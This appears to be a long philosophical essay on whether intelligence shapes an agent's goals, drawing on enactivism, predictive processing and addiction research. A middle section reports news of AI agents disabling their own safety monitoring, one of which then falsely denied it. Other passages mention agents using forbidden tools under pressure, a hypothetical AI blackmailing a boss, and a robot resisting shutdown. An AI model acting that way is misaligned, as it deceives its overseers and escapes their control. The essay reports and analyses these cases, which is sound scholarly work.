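De Blanc tries instead to translate the goal, and tests the method on a very small world. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program looks for the translation that makes the old and new models best reproduce each other's predictions. Translating a place into the old model, predicting the effect of a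 step there and translating the result back should give nearly what the new model predicts, and the same should hold in the other direction. The best translation the program found matches each end with the same end, the second place with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It splits the middle place about equally between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

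The same translation gives a less comfortable result for an agent that wanted to stand in the third of the four places:

| Place in the new corridor | Value if the old goal was the right end | Value if the old goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

In the old corridor, the third place was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, these descriptions refer to different places. The translation assigns full value to the place beside the right end and half value to the middle, but nothing in the agent's old goal favours that choice over the reverse. An agent that wants to preserve its goal can't choose between the two readings by asking which serves the goal better, because the answer depends on which reading it uses. The usual argument for stable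 goals therefore fails here.

Some concepts, such as temperature, survive a change of theory better than others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden concepts. Alice wants a guarantee that her concept can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his are. If Bob's concepts, like hers, account for everything that separate parts of the observations have in common, she has this guarantee exactly when each part alone is enough to reveal her concept.

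The temperature of a gas at equilibrium passes this test. An observer can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the details of that chunk give them no further information about a distant one. A machine that switched to describing the gas with quantum physics could therefore still find the temperature in its new terms, as long as its predictions about the gas stayed the same. A real room with a radiator and a cold window isn't at equilibrium, so the guarantee is weaker there, although Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that tolerates small errors. It is much less clear that "a fair wage" or "a dignified death" would pass. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent that *can* recover its old concept will still care about it.

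Taylor also argues that reflection makes preferences more consistent. An agent with little computing power can't check all its preferences against one another, so it may prefer counting sand to making paperclips, making paperclips to making titanium cubes, and making titanium cubes to counting sand. It would pay a little for each swap and keep returning to the option it started with. A more capable agent would notice this cycle and remove it, which would change its goals. But it could do so by reversing any one of the three preferences, and its favourite option would depend on which one it reversed. More thought would therefore make the agent consistent, but wouldn't make it agree with other agents, let alone with people.

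These arguments weaken the strong form more than Bostrom's thesis, which they leave mostly intact because it concerns only what is possible. A defender of the strong form can reply that finding out what counts as a paperclip is part of working out how to make paperclips, which the strong form allows to be hard. This reply is plausible when the old concept has one obvious successor, as temperature does, but in the corridor example the agent has no further fact to find out.

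*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that builds on Taylor's thesis, argues that the drift has a direction. A brilliant paperclip maker is possible, according to the essay, but the question is which machines would survive training, self-modification and competition. A machine devoted to paperclips must preserve its concept of a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes, and must resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wants intelligence for its own sake doesn't have to do either, so competition should favour it.

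The essay's evidence is mostly analogy, such as the primate urge to explore and gain status that eventually led to rockets and category theory. It seems that a machine able to run a solar system could easily remember what a paperclip is, and the essay admits that a paperclip maker might win early and suppress its rivals before the pressure took effect. The essay also says what would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes.

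### Changed goals need not be good ones

Cooper criticises people who conclude that alignment is extremely unlikely because they expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. If goals depend partly on intelligence, these pessimists have overstated their case. But intelligence could influence goals in any direction. According to the essay on selection pressure, the winning machines probably won't care whether people survive.

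Even a superintelligence that discovered moral truth might not be safe for people. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill everyone. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine gets almost the whole accessible universe and people keep the Milky Way. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* considers the discovery that nothing is worth pursuing. If greater intelligence made the truth of nihilism plainer, a very intelligent agent could do more or less anything.

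*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) adds that attempts to make AI friendly might backfire if Kant was right that the desires of rational agents converge. To look after people reliably, a superintelligence would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and to suffer, and so would have to be a rational agent. It might then adopt some higher purpose in which people don't matter, which a cruder machine would lack the insight to discover.

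Häggström also describes a possibility, which he credits to Armstrong, between machines being able to keep any goal and all of them converging on the same one. As machines reflect, their goals might settle at one of a limited number of resting points, some much better for people than others. If so, developers could not give a superintelligence any goal they liked and expect it to last. They would have to find out where the resting points are and start the machine with goals that lead to a good one.

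## The enactivist view that thinking depends on a living thing's needs

Müller and Cannon start with a mind that already understands things and ask how its understanding will affect its goals. Enactivists doubt that a mind without needs could understand anything. Aquinas held that wanting follows from knowing, because the will wants what the intellect presents as good. Enactivists reverse this order and hold that a creature knows its surroundings because it needs things from them.

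The term "enaction" comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* describes several versions of the view, all of which draw on living systems to explain minds. The original version, which Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo have since developed, is the most relevant to intellect and will.

### What sugar is to a bacterium

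A living cell makes its own parts. Its membrane keeps the chemicals inside close enough to react, and the reactions produce the material that repairs the membrane. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, calls such a system autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-producing". In an autopoietic system, a network of processes produces components that regenerate the network and separate the system from its surroundings.

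Varela describes a simulation of a minimal case, which he and two colleagues published in 1974. Particles of a raw material and a few catalysts moved at random on a grid. The catalysts turned the raw material into links, which could join into chains and decayed after a while. Some chains closed into loops. Raw material could pass through a loop but catalysts could not, so a catalyst inside a loop kept making new links, which could patch gaps in the loop.

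Such a system can also fail. *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) calls a process precarious if it would stop without support from the rest of its network. A membrane falls apart when metabolism stops repairing it, but a chess program stays on disk whether or not anyone runs it.

Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, argue that self-production alone is not enough for a mind, because the only standard it sets is whether the system keeps going. A creature that acts to improve its condition must also register degrees of better and worse, such as being more or less hungry. Enactivists call this ability adaptivity. Sense-making is behaviour guided by standards that come from a system's own need to keep going.

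The usual example of sense-making is a bacterium in water where sugar is more concentrated on one side. The bacterium tumbles until it happens to face towards more sugar, then swims forward. The sugar is food only because the bacterium can use it to stay alive, and a chemist could describe the sugar completely without mentioning bacteria or food. Varela therefore distinguishes a creature's environment, as a physicist or chemist would describe it, from its world, which contains what matters to it and which a pebble in the same water would lack.

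On this view, cognition requires concern, because knowing something fundamentally means responding to it as good or bad for one's own survival, which enactivists call sense-making. Di Paolo and Thompson accept that people also solve abstract problems, but they say that this ability "presupposes" sense-making. The concern need not be felt. *Could All Life Be Sentient* (2025) finds a gap between responding to what is valuable and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant, so a bacterium could respond to sugar as good for it without feeling anything.

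Experiments support part of this picture. Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that hunger often affects whether bacteria swim towards food, although biologists long assumed that it didn't. Some species ignore chemicals that they can't digest, even when these excite their sensors as food would. If experimenters stop bacteria from digesting one food, the bacteria no longer swim towards it, though they still swim towards others. When another usable food is already present, they stop pursuing any of the chemicals studied.

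These results are good evidence that what a bacterium approaches depends on what it needs, but weaker evidence that what it detects does. A follower of Hume could say that the sensors respond in the same way to food and to its indigestible analogue, and that only the appetite differs, much as two people can share a belief but want different things. Enactivists would answer that a sensor's response isn't yet cognition, but that answer relies on their definition of cognition, which the experiments don't test.

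### Too many possibilities

The argument from relevance is more likely to persuade someone who doesn't accept the enactivist definition. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, considers an agent that first builds a neutral model of the world, then works out where every course of action would lead, and only then consults its values. This agent would never finish the second step. Even in chess, which is far better defined than most situations in life, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

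A player copes by ignoring most of the moves. If she looks six turns ahead and considers all 30 moves at each turn, she faces 729 million sequences. If only three moves at each turn seem worth considering, she faces 729. But something has to pick out those three before she has worked out where they lead.

Heylighen says that values do this job, as "relevance filters" that determine what an agent notices. Evolution has given animals a great many of them. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The taste is a judgement that the berry is bad and also an implicit prediction that eating it will cause illness, so Heylighen thinks that knowledge and values cannot be separated in practice. (The predictive-processing view goes further and treats desires themselves as predictions.)

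He argues that large language models also avoid the explosion of possibilities by absorbing values. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10^2000 forms. A model picks one word at a time, so it scores only five million candidates instead of comparing every possible answer. Its scores reflect people's values, because those values affected the writing it learned from. A model given "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong", and almost never with "a type of motor sport".

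Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn values and knowledge together from the same text. If someone asked a very intelligent model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it might invent new materials, but it would not suggest making paperclips out of people, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

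### Some values or particular ones

The argument from relevance makes a convincing case that a capable agent needs *some* way to tell what deserves its attention, but it does not show that the agent needs any particular values. A chess program finds promising moves without needing to survive, and the bribed chess player can use the same sense of relevance as an honest player. A paperclip maker would be as selective as a bacterium, but by a different standard, noticing steel and power stations and ignoring poetry.

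Heylighen also argues that a single goal can't supply enough filters for the real world. Animals have many values, which often conflict, and he thinks this makes them adaptable. A sound in the bushes can make fear override hunger at once, without any calculation of overall benefit. This is a good reason to doubt that the first highly capable agents will have one simple goal. But an agent could acquire fear or curiosity as habits that help it make paperclips, and then its many filters would still serve one goal.

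He also argues that no AI could carry out the plans people fear, such as eliminating every obstacle to its goal, because the list of obstacles is endless. It would include termites, meteorites and software bugs, and removing one obstacle may create another. He is right that an AI could not eliminate every obstacle, but a plan can succeed without that. An army can take a city without first listing everything that might go wrong, and an AI that dealt with only the few most likely obstacles could do great harm if people were among them.

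Heylighen's case about language models is stronger as a claim about training than about what is possible. A network that learns to predict human writing must learn a lot about what people value. But, like the paperclip maker, it can represent those values without having them as goals. Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts would include criminal plans to commit murder or steal property, but crime novels contain many such plans, and a model that can write dialogue for a detective can usually write it for a murderer too.

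He writes that models "will by default give ethical answers", and that they will not make unethical continuations because these are so improbable. The record of OpenAI's agents counts against the second claim. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied it.

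We can't tell from 19 cases how often agents misbehave, so "by default" could still be right if it means "usually". But Heylighen's example concerns what a model says, while these cases concern what agents did during a job, and the two can differ. The models that Sehwag and colleagues tested nearly always said they were not allowed to use the harmful tools, but many used them under pressure.

Heylighen accepts that AI systems can misbehave. He imagines an AI that tries to save a user from dismissal by finding material to blackmail the boss, and he says that developers need to train models to reject such steps. He also warns that pushing a model to maximise one measure encourages it to exploit loopholes. Reinforcement learning on task success can apply that kind of pressure, so his account gives a reason to expect worse conduct from agents trained this way than from a model that only predicts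 text. But training models to reject harmful steps is hard to reconcile with his claim that knowledge and values are inseparable. If developers can train a model to refuse blackmail without making it worse at planning, they have changed its values without changing its knowledge.

### Making machines more like people

Michael Cannon, who wrote with Müller about the two senses of "intelligence", has based a practical proposal on enactivism. In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most alignment researchers treat intelligence as the ability to solve a given problem, and so they look for the right way to state the problem. The risk is that they state it wrongly, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and his food turned to gold too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that machines should start out uncertain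 about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Cannon thinks this only moves the difficulty up a level, because the machine's problem is now to find out what the problem is.

He would prefer machines that find the same things relevant as people do. His argument runs as follows:

1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
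3. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.
4. If AI and people are similar kinds of being, they will therefore have similar values.

Cannon therefore argues that developers should make AI as similar to people as they can, which he calls ontological alignment. At the "high bandwidth" end, the AI would be a precarious, living system that has to maintain itself. It would have a body and physical and social surroundings, and would extend its reach with tools. At the "low bandwidth" end, it would reason as people do but still be a machine.

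The last step of the argument doesn't follow. Values can depend on what kind of being one is and also on many other things. The two chess players are the same kind of being, with the same need for food and sleep, yet one of them wants to lose. Cannon admits that similarity guarantees nothing, and gives the example of people threatening one another with nuclear weapons. He claims more modestly that similar beings would at least see a problem in similar terms, so a machine like us, told to solve climate change, would realise that killing everyone is not a solution. Heylighen's account suggests that a language model can learn this from text, without a body.

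Cannon's proposal might also make AI more dangerous. Heylighen warns that if AI agents had to grow and reproduce independently, they might compete with people for electricity and evolve values that conflict with human ones. Cannon would deliberately give a machine needs of its own, and creatures with the same needs often fight over resources. He does acknowledge that a more humanlike machine would lose some of the advantages of a tireless one.

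### No goals of its own, or no thought at all

Enactivists conclude that present AI has no goals of its own and that it cannot truly think. These claims need separate tests. Heylighen accepts the first, saying that language models' goals come from their users, but he rejects the second and considers the models highly intelligent.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) also supports the first conclusion, describing how users supply the direction that a model amplifies "without possessing will". Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask more precisely whether a system can judge its own success, and whether it does so by its own standards. They answer no to both for language models, because these models learn by imitating human text and depend on outside signals to evaluate their output. That is a fair description of pretraining, and in reinforcement learning developers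 still decide what earns a high score.

So if a system's goals are its own only when they come from its need to keep itself going, present models have no goals of their own. This is less reassuring than Heylighen suggests. The bribed chess player got her goal from someone else, and it still guides every move she makes. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why agents weakened its monitoring, but said they might have been showing "benign" over-persistence. If so, they were pursuing someone else's task too hard. Cannon quotes Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot told to fetch coffee could resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off.

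The second conclusion, that AI cannot think, has become much harder to defend since AI systems solved major mathematical problems in 2026. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied some of the judgement about which approach was worth trying.

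The invariant subspace problem is therefore a cleaner test. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model settled the question by finding a counterexample, and that a formal version of its argument passed computer proof checkers.

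Heylighen calls mathematics a "closed-world" domain, in which more computing power greatly improves performance. A computer can check a finished proof, but finding one requires choosing where to look. If a prover had 30 possible steps at each of 60 points, it would face the same 4 × 10^88 sequences as the chess player. Anthropic's model succeeded at a search of this kind with no metabolism and no survival at stake. So, at least in mathematics, a system can pick out what is relevant without a living thing's needs. Mathematics may be unusual in this respect, and Heylighen cites early evidence that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions.

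These results sharpen a dilemma that *Sense-Making Reconsidered* poses. Language models now have a command of language that enactivists had long thought impossible without sense-making. Either the models make sense of things without a living body, or this command of language doesn't require sense-making. The paper accepts the first option and proposes that enactivists recognise language models as a new kind of sense-maker, with a body made of technology.

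That would preserve the link between thinking and concern, but it would give up most of the biology that explained it. Enactivists would have to say what a model has at stake when it proves a theorem, without pointing to a membrane or a food supply. If they can say only that the model picks out relevant steps, then "sense-making" means only competence. The term is already used loosely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers use it simply for the self-regulating activity of living systems, while others include care, concern and evaluation.

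*Sense-Making Reconsidered* resists the second option because it might undermine the view that human thought is bound up with lived experience, but the option is compatible with that view. Bats need echoes to find insects even though swallows find them by sight. Similarly, people may depend on their needs to judge what is relevant even if machines can do so without having any. Enactivists would have to give up only the claim that *all* thinking depends on a living thing's needs.

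Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, suggests a way to keep more of the original view. He argues that language models don't understand meaning but can do remarkably well without it, because they learn patterns from people who do understand it. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) similarly calls the models "phantoms of our own languaging". On this view, solving problems still requires sense-making, but someone else can have done it. This is a good account of where the models' abilities came from, though the borrowed patterns must be rich enough to produce a counterexample that no mathematician had found. But if it is right, a system can acquire an ability from living things without acquiring the needs that gave rise to it, so a very capable intellect can exist without a will of the kind enactivists thought it required.

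## The predictive-processing view that desires are predictions

Some supporters of predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works, claim that wanting something is a way of thinking about it. This goes further than the enactivist claim that thinking depends on a living thing's needs. These supporters argue that the brain has one basic kind of state, the prediction, and that a desire is a prediction so firm that the body acts to make it come true. If they are right, Hume was wrong to treat beliefs and desires as distinct, because one state can be both.

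Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, set out the theory before criticising it:

1. Higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower areas, down to the signals that arrive from the senses.
2. Lower areas send back the error, which is the mismatch between the prediction and what actually arrives.
3. The brain reduces the error either by revising the prediction to match the world (perceptual inference) or by acting so that the world comes to match the prediction (active inference).

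Someone who sips a drink expecting coffee and tastes tea stops predicting coffee. Action instead makes a prediction true. To reach for a mug, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand already holding it. The prediction is false at first, and reflexes move the arm until it is true. Similarly, a hungry rat presses a lever for food because it expects not to be hungry later, and so expects itself to press. A follower of Hume would say the rat wants food and believes pressing the lever will bring some.

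Whether the brain revises a prediction or acts on it depends on precision, the weight it gives a signal based on how reliable it takes the signal to be. Suppose the brain predicts that a hand is at a mug 30 centimetres away, while the senses indicate that the hand hasn't moved. In a simple model, the brain's estimate is an average weighted by precision. If the senses have nine times the precision of the prediction, the estimate is 3 centimetres from the hand's starting position, and the brain has mostly given up its prediction. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the senses, the estimate is 27 centimetres, so the brain keeps its prediction and a large error remains until the hand moves.

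The philosopher Andy Clark defends this view in *Beyond desire?* (2019), where he writes that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". On his account, my desire for a glass of water is a prediction that I am drinking one now, and I get rid of the resulting error by drinking. Clark goes further than Spinoza, who identified the will with the intellect but used "will" to mean only affirming and denying, not desire.

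Clark also defends the view in *Controlled Optimism*, written with Van de Cruys and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed much of the theory's mathematics. They argue that a state can change between the roles of goal and belief. For example, a child's view of herself as brilliant at maths works as something like a goal, but it becomes something like a belief when she finds that she isn't very good and lowers her expectations. They add that some firm predictions are innate, such as the prediction of healthy blood sugar, while people acquire others through habit or from parents and friends.

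### Why anyone leaves a dark room

If the brain's only aim is to reduce prediction error, it is odd that people don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this "dark-room problem" in a dialogue between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The physicist answers that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and not only on how much its sensations vary. A football fan who arrives at an empty stadium will be surprised, even though little is happening there. People will leave the dark room because they expect a varied world, while animals that evolved in caves expect darkness and stay in it.

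Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that hunger alone wouldn't make him leave the dark room, because hunger is easy to predict. In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote in *The Dark Room Problem*, he imagines lying there with his eyes shut and predicting, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Hunger makes him leave only if he also predicts that he *won't* be hungry, and keeps predicting it even when he is. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept this, and say that people's predictions about themselves must be optimistic.

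Sun and Firestone accept that such predictions would make people leave the room, but worry that predictions like these could explain anything. On this view, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had similarly tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves with nobody to reward them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves.

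Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that ordinary explanations, such as that people do charitable things because they want to act charitably, are just as circular. That is fair, but the predictive theory can avoid the circularity if scientists can work out a creature's predictions from its body, habitat and history before seeing what it does. Van de Cruys and colleagues say this is possible, but they don't do it for anything as complicated as giving to charity.

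In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object to the word "optimistic". Predicting a feast is optimistic for most people, but an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation. What counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, so a theory that relies on optimism reintroduces desires. Some defenders of the theory also dislike the word. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in this sense, because it too would expect to end up where it characteristically does.

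Pessimistic predictions are a harder problem. Suppose you are going out for the evening and, knowing yourself, predict that you will drink too much. If confident predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make you drink, and your friends, who predict the same, should encourage you. But you may instead ask them to stop you. Van de Cruys and colleagues had argued that predictions about the body's movements have a special link to action. This helps explain how a prediction can move an arm, but not why the brain should act on a prediction of refusing the fourth drink when it is more confident of accepting it. If confidence doesn't distinguish the predictions a person tries to fulfil from those she tries to prevent, something else must, and it looks very much like wanting.

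### Predictions that must stay fixed and must also change

Klein developed his second objection in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) from David Lewis's claim that any values can go with any beliefs. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain it in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". For this prediction to make a thirsty person drink, evidence must not be able to change it. Otherwise, after a few hours without water, she could remove the prediction error by concluding that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she ought to change the prediction at once.

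If she had predicted from the start that she drinks when thirsty unless the water is contaminated, she would also have needed exceptions for religious fasts, hunger strikes and countless other cases, and nobody is born knowing about fasts. On Hume's view, she can stop wanting that water without changing her other beliefs.

Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the brain adjusts precision instead. A hunger striker still predicts that she will eat, but for a time her political expectations have higher precision and override that prediction. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) likewise starts from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority. This answers part of Klein's objection, because one prediction can outweigh another without replacing it. But the brain still has to raise the right precision at the right time. Junker and colleagues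 warn that an explanation in which the *person* adjusts her precision as she sees fit assumes what it was meant to explain.

Yon and colleagues argue that one state can't be a belief and a desire at the same time. When I reach for a mug, a single state can't represent both where my hand is and where I want it to be. In the predictive account, the brain handles this by reducing the precision it assigns to sensory evidence about the hand until the movement is complete. A prediction that acts as a desire therefore can't also track where the hand is, because it is given more weight than the evidence. Yet people do track their hands during a reach, since they see and correct for a disturbance halfway through.

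This is good evidence against the brain having only one state for the hand, but it has many. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, as long as others do. A defender of the view could say that one prediction is about where the hand is now and another is about where it will be in half a second. That would solve the mug problem, but the brain would then have one state that follows the evidence and another that guides the movement, which is most of what Hume's followers claim.

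The one-state view also has an odd consequence for the orthogonality thesis. If wanting is firmly predicting, then a machine that wants paperclips must expect a world full of them, and keep expecting it even when it sees very few. Its goal would be a lasting false belief about the world. This would count against Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which says that pursuing a strange goal involves no special difficulty or defect. But a machine that wanted people to be happy would have the same defect. Accuracy would weaken good and bad goals alike, so the view gives no reason to expect a more intelligent machine to be kinder. Van de Cruys and colleagues see a similar trade-off in people, and suggest that depression goes with both greater realism and less motivation.

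### A preference written as a probability

Junker and colleagues think that both sides have overlooked a change in the theory. Its older version, which they call optimistic, explains action by stubborn predictions and faces all the objections above. Since 2015, Friston and others have also used a version in which an agent compares possible courses of action, or policies, before choosing one. It gives each policy a score called expected free energy. Free energy is a quantity that an organism can calculate and that is never less than its surprise, meaning how improbable its sensations are according to its own model. Expected free energy applies the idea to the future, and the agent favours the policies with the lowest scores:

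G(policy) = expected distance from preferred outcomes − expected information gain

The second term makes the agent curious. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, use it to explain why people leave dark rooms, since going out increases error at first but teaches them things that reduce it later. Sun and Firestone answer that this explanation is incomplete, because people replay favourite songs they know by heart, and a dying patient may take the trip she always wanted despite having little time left to use what she learns.

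The first term covers such cases. It compares a policy's probable outcomes with a list of preferred outcomes, expressed as probabilities. Suppose a hungry rat in a dark corner can either stay there or go and press a lever. It thinks the lever is equally likely to work or to be broken. Its preferences give food a probability of 90 per cent and no food 10 per cent. The distance of an outcome, in bits, is −log₂ of its preferred probability, or about 0.2 for food and 3.3 for no food.

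If the rat stays, it will certainly get no food and will learn nothing, so the score is 3.3. If it presses the lever, the expected distance is halfway between 0.2 and 3.3, or about 1.7. It will also gain one bit of information by finding out whether the lever works. Subtracting that bit gives a score of 0.7, so the rat presses. The table shows the same calculation for a rat with no preference and for one that would rather not have food.

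| Preferred outcomes | Score for staying | Score for pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 90%, no food 10% | 3.3 − 0 = 3.3 | 1.7 − 1 = 0.7 | Press |
| Food 50%, no food 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Press, from curiosity |
| Food 10%, no food 90% | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 1.7 − 1 = 0.7 | Stay |

All three rats have the same beliefs about the lever. The first and third make opposite choices only because their preferences differ, as the honest and bribed chess players did. Although these preferences are probabilities, they function as desires.

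Junker and colleagues find the same division in the usual computer models, which store three tables of numbers. Table A holds what the agent expects to observe in each situation, B holds how one situation leads to another under each policy, and C holds the outcomes the agent prefers. In their example, an agent that prefers to see red explores a world where everything is blue. It updates A and correctly learns to expect blue, but C doesn't change, so the agent still wants to see red without being wrong about the world.

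Some of the theory's developers describe preferences as just a kind of prior belief. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this mathematics means any set of probabilities, and that the role of those probabilities depends on how the agent uses them, just as Anscombe's shopper and detective use matching lists differently.

Junker and colleagues discuss simulations in which an agent updates its preferences, C, in the same way as its beliefs, so that it comes to prefer whatever it has met most often. They compare it to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, notices that spaghetti has come up slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it must be her favourite. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out obstacles. Keeping C in a separate table from beliefs therefore won't stop the agent from ending up wanting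 whatever it expects if the same evidence changes both tables in the same way.

So the theory's supporters can keep a single kind of state with a single rule for updating it, but this leaves much of action and the learning of values unexplained. Or they can explain these by adding preferences that change independently of beliefs, but this brings back Hume's distinction. Goals and knowledge can vary separately in this second version even if, as a supporter might reply, everything in it is still a probability and the brain still uses only one kind of material. An engineer could change only table C and give the agent a new goal without changing its knowledge, much as someone can give LeCun's kind of robot planner a new goal picture.

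Junker and colleagues also make a weaker argument about ties. They doubt that a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay could choose one if it had only predictions of equal precision. But expected utility doesn't break ties either. If the example shows that predictive processing is missing something, then the theory of belief and desire is missing it too, and a voluntarist would say that it is the will.

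### Evidence from brains

The mathematics shows that an agent can keep preferences separate from predictions, but it doesn't show that people do. Much of the evidence about brains comes from research on addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review three decades of work on their own theory that the brain chemical dopamine drives wanting but not liking. They measured liking in rats by facial expressions, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions never chose to eat or drink. When experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats still licked their lips as usual. They could also learn to dislike the taste, so they had not simply stopped reacting to food.

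Studies of people have had similar results. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards.

In another experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons to get an infusion into a vein. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Similarly, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

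These results are strong evidence that wanting and enjoying depend on partly different systems. They are weaker evidence about intellect and will, because enjoying something isn't a belief about it. The button results are more relevant, since the users' choices differed from what they sincerely reported. But a person's brain can register which button does something without the person being able to say so, and a prediction of that kind could have guided the users' choices.

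Berridge (2023) argues more directly that desire can separate from prediction, and that people or animals can even want something they remember and predict to be bad. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes one test of this idea, in which a bodily need for salt increased the pull of a cue for salt beyond what earlier learning alone would produce. The need also made the salt taste better, so the test separated wanting from learned predictions but not from liking.

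Clark could still describe all this in his own terms. An addict who expects no pleasure from a drug and takes it anyway may have two predictions, one about how the drug will feel and another about what she is going to do. Researchers can show that different brain systems handle these predictions and that damage to one system may spare the other. It is harder for them to show whether the second prediction is "really" a desire or a prediction that works like one. Their findings still count against the idea that the brain has one all-purpose store in which any change to what a person expects must also change what she wants.

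Brain damage can severely impair practical decisions while sparing the skills an IQ test measures. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a well-known case, a man called EVR who had lost part of both frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. His IQ was still well above average, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt, and could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing the menus and seating of one restaurant after another. This doesn't show that the surgeons removed his will and left his intellect. He still wanted to eat, but he seems to have lost the ability to tell which differences between restaurants were worth thinking about. Aquinas would have counted that as partly a failure of judgement. An IQ test would be a poor way to detect it, because people taking the test are told what problem to solve and when to stop.

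## Whether behaviour can reveal goals apart from beliefs and skill

An IQ tester sets the task, but an observer who only watches what somebody does has to infer their goals, beliefs and skill together. A chess player who leaves her queen to be taken may want to lose it, may believe it is safe, or may be too weak a player to have checked. In *Desire as belief II*, the online edition of a 1996 paper, Lewis (2009) sums up Hume's view as the claim that our actions "serve our values according to our credences" (credences are degrees of belief). If that is right, belief and desire jointly produce every action, and an observer sees only the action.

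### Exchanging belief for value

Because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, one can multiply the probability of a state of the world by some factor, divide every utility in that state by the same factor, and get the same total for every action. (The new probabilities must still add up to 1.) Suppose Ruth and Leo are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

| | Ruth | Leo |
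|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Utility of carrying it in rain | 8 | 4 |
| Utility of carrying it in dry weather | 4 | 6 |
| Utility of leaving it in rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of leaving it in dry weather | 6 | 9 |
| Expected utility of carrying it | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4.5 | 4.5 |

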